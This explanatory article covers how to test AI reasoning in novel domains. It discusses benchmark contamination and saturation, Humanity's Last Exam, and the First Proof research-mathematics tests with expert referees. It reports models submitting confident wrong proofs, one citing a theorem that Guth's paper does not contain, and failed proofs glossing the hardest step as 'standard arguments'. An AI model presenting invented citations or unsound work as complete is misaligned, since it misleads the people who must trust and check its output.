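# How to test AI reasoning in unfamiliar domains with expert human graders

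## What a hard test of reasoning requires

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Developers and outside testers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A reasoning benchmark should contain problems that a system has to work out for itself. This is hard to guarantee because the training text includes so much of what people have written that a problem its author thinks is new may already appear there with its solution.

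Companies use benchmark results to decide whether to deploy a model, and governments use them to make policy (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026). Both need benchmarks that test reasoning when the work has no precedent, such as when a company considers letting a model do research unsupervised, or a regulator has to judge what a model could do in a field where nobody has tried it.

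### One answer, three routes

Vals AI, a firm that tests models, includes a genetics question among the worked examples on *GPQA Diamond*, its results page for one version of a well-known science test. In some population, one person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele, a gene variant that has its effect only in people with two copies of it. The population is in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, which means roughly that each person's two copies of the gene are independent draws from a common pool. What proportion of people carry the allele but will not develop the cancer? The answer is 38 in 400.

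A model might produce 38/400 from memory, since the question and the solution are on the open web. It might also use a familiar method, the textbook formula. If q is the allele's share of the pool and p = 1 − q, then q² of people have two copies and 2pq have exactly one. Here q² = 1/400, so q = 0.05, and 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which is 38/400. Or a model that never saw the formula in training might work out the answer by reasoning. If one person in 400 drew the bad copy twice, one draw in 20 must be bad, and a person can draw one bad copy and one good one in two orders.

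The tester sees 38/400 each time and awards the same point. Asking the model to show its steps helps less than one might hope, because a model that has memorized a solution can reproduce its steps too.

A model can also score highly yet perform inconsistently on closely related problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped in families of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across a family. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misreading images, so the drop doesn't directly measure memorised reasoning. Still, it is a reason not to infer from one correct answer that a model could solve a closely related problem.

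### Terms

The *training distribution* is the range of material and task types a developer trained a model on. Companies that sell models usually do not disclose it. A *novel domain* is a subject, rule system or body of work whose content and methods are absent, or nearly absent, from a model's training material. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems, their answers or close copies of them in the training material. The genetics question would be contaminated if a model had trained on the page that prints it. Training on a textbook that explains the formula would make the question familiar but not contaminate it. A *held-out task* is a problem that test organisers keep from model developers and the public until after the test.

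A *rubric* is a set of written criteria and score levels that graders use to decide what to credit and penalise. An *expert grader*, or referee, is a person qualified in the problem's field who judges whether the submitted reasoning is sound. An *LLM judge* is a language model used as a grader. A *harness* is software around a model that may split a problem into steps, call the model many times, keep notes or check work. A score achieved with a harness therefore reflects both the model and the software. *Saturation* occurs when the best systems score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

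### A novel domain, held-out tasks, expert graders

A test meant to isolate reasoning needs all three of these, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time.

A hard test of reasoning needs a novel domain, because only that rules out the possibility that a model succeeded by applying a known method. Suppose the organisers write new genetics problems, keep them secret and hire geneticists to grade the answers, but use only textbook material. A model could give correct, properly argued solutions to every problem by putting different numbers into the Hardy-Weinberg formula. The test would then measure command of a known method, which is worth measuring but is different from reasoning in an unfamiliar domain. A novel domain may be a rule system invented for the test, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3, or the frontier of an active field, as in the First Proof tests of research mathematics.

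Tasks need to be held out even when the domain is new. Suppose the only existing material on a subject is a page, posted a year ago, that contains the test problems and their solutions. A model trained on that page could pass by copying the solutions, and the graders would not notice because the copied proofs would be sound.

Finally, a hard test of reasoning needs expert graders because final answers alone don't show whether the reasoning was sound. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a bad argument can reach a correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a large benchmark of expert questions, ran into this problem. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the exam's question writers were encouraged to alter a question, for instance by changing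 the number of options, when a model got it right by faulty reasoning. This makes lucky answers rarer but doesn't identify the ones that remain. When a problem calls for an argument and has no short answer, someone has to follow the argument, and in a novel domain there are no marked solutions to compare it with. An LLM judge is cheaper, but its reliability is most doubtful on this kind of material.

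Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones, but this is weak evidence against keeping tasks secret. They measured whether the top models' scores had bunched together, which can happen on a secret test simply because all of those models have become good at it. Secrecy protects a test's evidence of how models reached their answers, which saturation doesn't measure. Eight private benchmarks is also a small sample. The same study found that expert-made benchmarks stayed unsaturated longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though the crowdsourced ones were older on the whole and the researchers do not claim to have separated the two effects.

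### The recipe that stopped working

Few designers of well-known benchmarks tried to meet all three requirements, and for a long time they didn't need to. Epoch AI's May essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design: the tasks are text only, they take an expert a few hours at most, the output is easy to grade, and human experts still outperform models. A program can grade thousands of answers to such tasks overnight, and expert performance sets a level that models have yet to reach. Once they reach it, the leading models differ on only a handful of remaining questions, some of which may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer on file.

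Epoch AI's example of this is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice science questions. Testers mostly use its "diamond" subset of 198 questions, which expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts got right. GPT-4o, a leading model when it came out in May 2024, scored about 50% in Vals AI's runs. By September 1, 2026, the top score was 95.45% and the tenth-best model scored 93.18%, a difference of four or five questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, dropped it from its main index the same month.

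Akhtar and colleagues propose an index of saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the gap one would expect from chance alone. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top models' scores are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. They replace the number of questions in the standard error with its square root so that the size of the test doesn't dominate the index.

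In Vals AI's figures for GPQA Diamond, the gap between first and fifth place is 1.51 percentage points and its standard error is about 8.4, so R is about 0.18 and the index about 0.97. On the study's scale, 0.9 or more is very high. That label depends on using the square root of the number of questions. If all 198 questions are counted in full, the standard error falls to about 2.3 points and the index to about 0.64, which is moderate on the same scale. Even then, the gap is smaller than its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

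Epoch AI's advice is to give up at least one ingredient of the recipe:

- Text only. Staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%, on a job that took people well under half an hour.
- Short tasks. A long run of card games, for example, would show whether a system gets better at a game as a human player does.
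- Easy grading. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI suggests borrowing other existing practices in the same way, such as law reviews, conference prizes and short-story contests.
- Human superiority. Testers can pose mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, provided that a program can recognise a solution.

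Testers who want to measure reasoning in an unfamiliar domain should give up easy grading. Pictures and longer tasks make a benchmark harder, but looking only at the final output still doesn't show how the model reached it. The serious alternative is to use unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised an answer that does not exist, and a program can check its solution without an expert grader. But this limits testers to problems whose solutions a program can recognise. A model may also solve an open problem with a known technique that nobody had the patience to carry through.

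### Humanity's Last Exam

The most ambitious attempt to continue the old approach was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a preprint released that January, presented it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, meaning that every question has one short, checkable answer. The preprint had 3,000 questions, and the version published in *Nature* a year later has 2,500, from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. Some questions require long mathematical derivations, while others are closer to obscure facts, such as how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

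The organisers dropped candidate questions that particular models could already solve, a method called adversarial filtering. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model they tried got it wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers cut these down further. An LLM judge then marked the models' answers and was instructed to check only whether the final answer matched the one on file.

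Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, reported that models initially answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest, scored 8.0%. The organisers say this low score was partly by design, because o1 was one of the models they had filtered the questions against. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, but it was released after the organisers had published the questions, so its developer had access to them.

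In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the exam's answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that the literature does not count it as terrestrial matter.

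FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Every competent model will fail a question whose recorded answer is wrong, so the filter lets that question through, and the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. The organisers later reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found expert disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They estimate 15.4% for the whole public set. If the disputed answers are wrong, a system that reasoned perfectly would score about 85%, and a score well above that would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the answers.

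The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. It replaced the original in the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October. The new version is not saturated. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. But the questions are public, and according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an LLM checks only whether the final answer matches the reference answer, so a correct answer could still reflect memory or luck. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 78% on the reasoning half, so Opus 5.5's four-point lead came entirely from the knowledge half, where it scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

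## A complete example: the First Proof tests of research mathematics

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians pose problems that they have solved in their own research but not yet published. The organisers ran it three times in 2026, in February, June and October, with ten new problems each time. The February round was an experiment with almost no rules, and the organisers added most of the later rules because something had gone wrong earlier.

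### February: no grading

Eleven mathematicians organised the first batch. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explained that AI systems had become so good at searching the literature and restating questions in other forms that it was hard to tell whether a system had solved a problem or found an existing solution. They therefore used questions that had come up naturally in their own work. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less that, as far as they knew, had never appeared online or in a talk. Most were lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a bigger one.

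On February 5 the organisers published the questions along with encrypted answers. Encryption kept the answers hidden and prevented the organisers from changing them later unnoticed. For about a week anyone could try any AI system on the questions, with full internet access. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but enforced nothing. They had no funding and no grading scheme, and they said the ten questions were not yet a benchmark.

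They also ran their own trials, on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only the proofs for Questions 9 and 10 were correct. Both had close precedents. Question 9 was a four-dimensional variant of a theorem about three-dimensional arrays that its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published with colleagues in 2024. Question 10 asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The model's method was faster than the one Tammy Kolda had supplied with the question, but Kolda searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper. Question 1 had leaked, because Martin Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on a personal homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof.

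Wrong proofs took a lot of work to refute. Question 8 asked whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. The best AI attempts correctly smoothed the surface near each corner and then glued the pieces together. Mohammed Abouzaid, who had contributed the question, could tell at once that there had to be a gap in the gluing, but finding it in one of the attempts still took a careful reading. The gap was in a step that chose non-overlapping neighbourhoods for the corners and the edges, which is impossible because every edge runs into a corner. Abouzaid is a specialist and already knew the solution, while most people who looked at the February submissions had neither advantage.

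The other weakness was human help. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted ten attempts on February 14. Its chief scientist initially thought that six were probably correct. OpenAI later gave up on the attempt at Problem 2, and by February 20 it was confident that at least five were correct. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. They also asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The model was also still in training. It could solve Problems 9 and 10 at the start of the week, Problem 6 later on, and Problem 4 two days later, so the five proofs came from several versions of it.

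OpenAI disclosed all this and acknowledged that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation would require. Telling a model which strategy to retry and recognising which of its attempts is the good one are both mathematical help. Five correct proofs would still be impressive, but nobody knows how many the model would have found alone.

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that between them, the AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems. The organisers found some of the other submissions nearly impossible to vet.

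### June: how the second batch worked

For the second batch, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and raised money. They ran the systems and judged the proofs themselves, having left both tasks to the public in February. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to copy it.

They began in March by asking mathematicians in a wide range of fields for unpublished problems that needed a nonstandard insight. Contributors had to:

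- keep the problem away from AI systems, except in trial runs under an agreement that the provider would retain no data;
- write out a complete proof of at most eight pages, with accurate references;
- write a statement, before the test, of what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was, for instance how long it had taken them;
- do no paid work for AI companies from March to September.

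The advance statement is one of the most useful parts of the design because it recorded, before anyone had seen an AI system's answer, what the contributor considered the hard step.

In late April the contributors tried their problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and one because a model found a paper that quickly led to the answer. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems, so the set may be biased against those models. The organisers did not try GPT-5.5 Pro because they could not get it on the no-retention terms.

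An expert then refereed each human solution for correctness and clarity, and some contributors revised theirs in response. The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam show what can happen when test makers skip this step.

Any system could enter if it ran on models that the public could use by May 28. Castelvecchi (2026) noted in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this rule excluded Google's Aletheia, a specialised mathematics system, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools available to them. The results therefore do not show what the strongest systems of the time could do.

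Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt and no harness. The other three were harnesses from universities:

- ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro and could consult other companies' models.
- The Moonshot harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), also ran on GPT-5.5 Pro.
- Momus, from Princeton, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

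Teams could prepare on other material. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes practice runs on 33 problems, including 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich. Mathematicians commented on the output. The practice exposed crashes and a tendency to keep trying to fix the same gap in a proof without getting closer to a complete solution.

The organisers ran every system themselves between May 28 and June 1. For each system, they started a fresh rented server, loaded the ten problems in a single file and let the system work for up to 24 hours with no further input. Systems could use the internet to call their models and, to a limited extent, to fetch papers. Each system had to log everything and return ten documents of at most 12 pages each. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", whereas in February they called it unverified.

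### June: how the referees graded

The four systems produced 39 solutions, one short of the full 40 because ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6. The organisers gave each solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system was behind it. Problem contributors suggested referees, and the organisers recruited 30, three for each problem. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three of them reported on each solution, giving most weight to correctness but also commenting on novelty, exposition and citations. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then turned the reports into one of four verdicts:

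- *essentially flawless*, where any remaining disagreements are about style;
- *minor revisions*, for a few errors that one can readily correct;
- *major revisions*, where the strategy may work but repairing the proof would take significant work;
- *reject*, where the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions decides the score. Some referees asked where to draw it. The editors told them to imagine that a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixes the gap. If the referee would be confident enough in the result not to check it, the gap is minor. This is a good test because referees only have to decide whether they would need to do more checking, rather than how serious an error looks, which depends on taste.

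The editors also ruled that bad writing or missing citations could not lower the grade of a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", and this rule turned out to be important.

### June: results

Of the 39 solutions, the editors judged 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19.

| System | Passed, of 10 | Computing cost | Cost per pass | Running time |
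|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | $531 | 22.9 hours |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | $4,799 | $960 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 | 5.8 hours |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

The ProofCouncil figure leaves out Problem 6, and the organisers estimated the cost of Momus from list prices. The Princeton team reported technical faults that corrupted parts of its run, so its score may understate what the system can do.

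Seven problems received at least one pass. The UCLA harness passed the same five as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil, with the same main model, passed two others, Problems 3 and 5. So a harness can help a model solve more problems, but spending more on a harness does not guarantee that it will.

The referees agreed on whether a solution passed for 38 of the 39 solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every individual recommendation. The exception was the UCLA solution to Problem 7, where two referees asked for minor revisions and one for major. The referees worked in the same building and discussed points of mathematics, which may explain some of the agreement, but the result suggests that experts can apply the four-level scale consistently.

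An answer could pass without being complete. In Problem 3, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is counted independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the counted total is at least p with probability at least p. The full answer is unknown. The contributors had proved the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking the question to an old conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find that link, but it found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a further family, p = 2/k, that seemed to be new. All three referees thought the answer needed only minor revisions.

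The referees also noticed that in failed proofs, the systems tended to write out routine steps in detail but gave little detail for the hardest one, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. A grader who samples a few steps of such a proof will probably pick correct ones.

### Problem 2: a translated proof

You can make a Möbius band by giving one end of a paper strip a half twist and joining the ends, but this gets harder as the strip gets shorter. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip one unit wide must be more than √3 units long, which settled a conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years. His problem for First Proof was to prove that √3 is still the limit in a different setting. Paper bends but does not stretch, whereas in the new setting the strip is divided into triangles, and each one must shrink along one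 edge and stretch along the other two.

A solver could not just quote the published theorem, because it does not cover maps that stretch. Momus tried this, and the editors rejected its solution. But a solver who understood the published proof could carry it over to such maps step by step. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone who did not know it might need years.

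The other three systems all carried it over, and all three passed. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and used the paper's own terms, "T-patterns" and "bends", and its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro followed the paper in the first half of its argument but cited it only as background for the second half. The editors said a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it, but they asked for minor revisions because the mathematics was correct.

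Problem 2 required more than recall, because the systems had to find the right proof in the literature and rebuild it correctly for a different kind of map. But they did not have to come up with the missing idea that had stalled the field for decades. Schwartz had written beforehand that a correct solution unlike the published one would be wildly impressive, and none of the systems produced one. The closest was the second half of ProofCouncil's solution, where a construction from six triangles surprised the referees.

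### Problem 4: four failures

Larry Guth's problem is about maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never enlarge two-dimensional areas. The task is to show that if the first box is much thinner than the second, it must be large in at least one of two specified ways. No system came close to a proof, and the four attempts failed in quite different ways.

ProofCouncil made partial progress beyond the existing literature and clearly labelled its proof incomplete. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality without giving any reason to believe that inequality. The attempt cost $951, the most any system spent on a single problem. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem that was essentially the problem itself. It attributed this theorem to one of Guth's own papers, which contains no such theorem.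 Momus's proof has two false inequalities on its first page. Doubling the size of both boxes multiplies the left side of each inequality by 16 and the right side by 32, so neither can hold at every size.

The ChatGPT attempt is the most instructive for anyone recruiting graders. Every step after the invented theorem was valid, and the citation looked precise, so a grader had to know or read Guth's paper to see that the theorem wasn't in it.

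The contributors' own estimates do not suggest that Problem 4 was the hardest of the ten. Guth had needed about two weeks for it, at a third of his working time. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four or five months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, which two systems solved essentially without flaw. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in method. With only three unsolved problems, this is only an impression, but it fits what happened on Problem 2. It also suggests that the time a problem takes a person is a poor guide to how new it is for a model.

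### Problem 5: a new approach

Problem 5 comes from the study of equations with random noise. Its equation models a string fixed at both ends that random forces jostle everywhere and at all times, with an extra push that acts only where the string's height is exactly zero. The problem is to determine whether the string can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour, and the three contributors had proved that it cannot. The usual methods fail because the extra push is too irregular. Finding a way around this had taken the contributors four to five weeks and a mix of expertise that none of them had alone.

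ProofCouncil found a different way around it, for $313. It showed that the push is, in a precise sense, small compared with the noise. Any outcome that has probability zero in the long-run behaviour of the simpler equation, without the push, therefore also has probability zero here at any later time. A classical argument then finishes the proof. The intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the one in the human solution. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless but wanted clearer writing.

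ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a purportedly complete proof of the same statement. It used a theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only *almost* everywhere, and this difference was the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error. A model could produce a convincing wrong proof for $11, while a harness around the same model could produce a correct and original one, and only specialists could reliably tell them apart.

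### October: separate scores and negative marks

By October the organisers had two new problems to fix. Their June verdicts had not separated correctness from attribution, so "minor revisions" could mean either a small error or a correct proof that copied its ideas without credit. The systems had also submitted many wrong proofs with confidence, and each one took up the time of two or three experts.

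In the third batch, the referees therefore scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a wrong solution could now lose marks, while a blank answer, or one the system acknowledged was partial, scored zero. If a wrong proof loses as many marks as a right one gains, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

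The rest of the procedure stayed much the same, except that the human proofs could now run to 12 pages. Five systems had 24 hours each between October 2 and 5, and thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9. The number of correct solutions ranged from nine to none:

- ProofCouncil, now running mainly on GPT-6 Astra models, solved nine.
- GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model without a harness, solved seven.
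- MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved four.
- Siege, Anthropic's entry, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. It declined to submit anything on five problems.
- Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

On October 14, First Proof (2026) announced that each of the ten problems, unlike Problem 4 in June, had been solved by at least one system, ignoring faults of citation and exposition. The ProofCouncil harness solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but its run cost about $1,850 more ($1,888 compared with $36). Humanize cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors.

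The separate scores showed weaknesses that a single verdict would have hidden. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, though nine of the ten were correct.

The headline numbers count only correct solutions, so they leave out the negative marks, and a blank counts the same as a wrong proof. Siege was right on three of the five problems it attempted, and someone who needs to trust a system's output may care more about that rate than about its score of three out of ten. A tester who introduces a penalty should report the marks as well as the number of passes.

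### Six or seven?

Sources differ on ProofCouncil's score for June. The editors' verdicts give six passes, the number Castelvecchi reported in *Nature*. The October announcement implies seven, since it says ProofCouncil solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave "six or seven" and attributed the uncertainty to borderline answers.

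The more likely explanation is Problem 6. ProofCouncil returned nothing on it because OpenAI's servers kept producing errors until the harness ran out of time. The June report left the entry blank, but the organisers wrote that the system would plausibly have earned an "essentially flawless" grade otherwise. This was reasonable, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had earned that grade on its own and ProofCouncil had matched or beaten it on every other problem. Borderline verdicts are a less likely explanation, because the referees did not split across the pass line on any of ProofCouncil's nine solutions.

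The recorded score is therefore six out of ten, and seven is an estimate of what the system would have scored without the fault. Both are reasonable to report if they are clearly labeled. The fault also shows why a test needs a rule for technical failures before it starts. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's own solution to Problem 6 came from a separate retry.

### Why the batches do not add up

Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the June and October results, which would give ProofCouncil 15 problems solved out of 20, because both the problems and the grading changed. In June a solution passed if its gaps were so small that nobody would need to check the repair. In October it passed if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale with penalties, which gave systems a reason to hold back doubtful proofs. ProofCouncil's main model was also a generation newer in October. The first batch cannot be pooled at all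 because nobody graded it formally.

For the same reasons, solving two more problems than last time is weak evidence of how much the systems improved. The October problems may have been easier or harder, and a difference of two out of ten is small. Comparisons within a batch are more reliable, because every system attempted the same problems and the same group of referees graded the answers.

Scores that developers obtain after the test also need to stay separate. Jiang and colleagues, who include members of the UCLA team, report in their paper on continual graph memory that a newer harness of theirs passed all ten June problems in September. By then the problems and solutions had been public for three months. The researchers switched off web search and kept the answers out of the solving sessions, but language models graded the solutions. One of the ten passes was a partial result, and Problem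 4 took a second run with no time limit and an intervention by the operator. This may well be a better system than any that took part in June, but its score of ten is not comparable with the earlier score of six.

### What the organisers do not claim

First Proof tests one part of mathematical research, proving statements that someone else has formulated. The organisers stress in both reports that choosing questions and inventing the right definitions matter at least as much. In June they wrote that they had no concrete proposals for testing either. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that AI had so far shown aptitude only for the solving part. A colleague of his had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one of them was really good.

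The limits on proof length narrow the test further. A problem with a proof of five, eight or 12 pages is usually part of a larger work, and the organisers said that many of the February questions were not important enough to publish on their own. Even at this length, the answers took so much work to check that Abouzaid counted the difficulty of checking among the main findings of the June round.

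The organisers plan to run a fourth batch in the first half of January 2027. They will test open-weight systems, whose models anyone can download, separately from the leading commercial ones. Humanize failed all ten problems that were hard enough to test the commercial systems, which reveals little about where its reasoning goes wrong.

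## Deciding what "new to the model" has to mean

Problem 2 of First Proof's June batch was unpublished, yet three systems solved it by adapting a published proof. Whether that counts as success on something new depends on what the test is for, and the test's designer has to decide this before collecting problems.

### Four degrees of novelty

A problem can be new in at least four ways, and each supports a different claim about a model that solves it.

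- A new item of a known type. An example is a school word problem with a fresh story and fresh numbers. A model that solves many of these has learned a method and isn't just repeating stored answers, but it may have seen that method thousands of times.
- A known skill under changed rules. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8, 35 + 48 is 84 and not 83. A model that gets such sums right can adjust a familiar procedure when told to.
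- A new combination of known methods. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, take the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river and add a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that gives 5 kg of lift when held. Each constraint is simple, but together they rule out the textbook solution. Success shows that a model can plan with familiar pieces that it has not seen put together in this way.
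- A domain with its own concepts. In the invented games of ARC-AGI-3, for example, players have to infer the rules for themselves. Success here supports the claim that a model can form and use concepts it did not get from training, which is what people usually mean by reasoning in an unfamiliar domain.

These degrees have no sharp boundaries between them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of some type with one that has seen 10,000. Solving the fourth may take multi-step reasoning, while solving the 10,001st may be closer to muscle memory. So "a known type" can range from barely familiar to heavily practiced.

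### Chollet's argument

The best-known case for taking novelty this seriously is Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the first ARC benchmark. Chollet argues that skill at a task shows little about intelligence unless one also knows what built-in knowledge and training the system had, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or training it on enough examples.

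Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would also work on other things, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. We can infer general ability from skill in people because we know roughly what they start with. We can't do the same for machines because their starting points vary so much. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience and the difficulty of the generalisation.

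The developers' knowledge matters too. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. The particular puzzles were new to the program, but its developer had studied that kind of puzzle and programmed in a method for solving it. Chollet calls the ability to handle tasks new to the system *system-centric generalization*, and the ability to handle tasks new to both the system and its developers *developer-aware generalization*. A test of general ability should measure the second, so its tasks should be new to both.

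For language models, "developers" has to include the people who build harnesses. ProofCouncil's team practised on other research problems before the June round of First Proof, and by October every team could also study the 20 problems from the first two batches. The October problems were new, but their format, a self-contained statement with a proof of a dozen pages, was already familiar. A test that reuses the same format loses some of its novelty even if no problems leak.

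*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, questions whether everything we call intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts that this is one sign of intelligence. A tester doesn't have to take sides. Chollet grants that skill is the right measure when the only goal is to get a particular task done, so a firm that needs tax returns filled in should test models on tax returns. His argument matters when someone wants to use results on a test to draw conclusions about tasks outside it.

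The harder, practical problem is that outsiders usually don't know what a commercial model trained on, so they can't calculate how efficiently it learned something. Experimenters have therefore mostly settled for making a task less familiar, keeping it otherwise as constant as they can, and seeing how the score changes.

### New items: GSM1k

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that the problems had leaked into the training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. They matched the two sets on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

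They then used people to check whether the new problems matched the old ones. Annotators saw four old problems and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen other annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier.

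Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Scores fell for almost all the Phi and Mistral models, but little or not at all for the leading models of the time. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But even models with large drops had learned something general. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems.

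*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap like this is equally consistent with imperfect matching, some unmatched kind of difficulty, or a model having adapted too closely to GSM8K's surface conventions. The human checks make the first explanation less likely, but they could not detect a difficulty that affects only models. School arithmetic no longer separates the leading models, so GSM1k is now useful mainly as an example of using people to check that new problems are no harder than the old ones.

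### Changed rules: "Reasoning or Reciting?"

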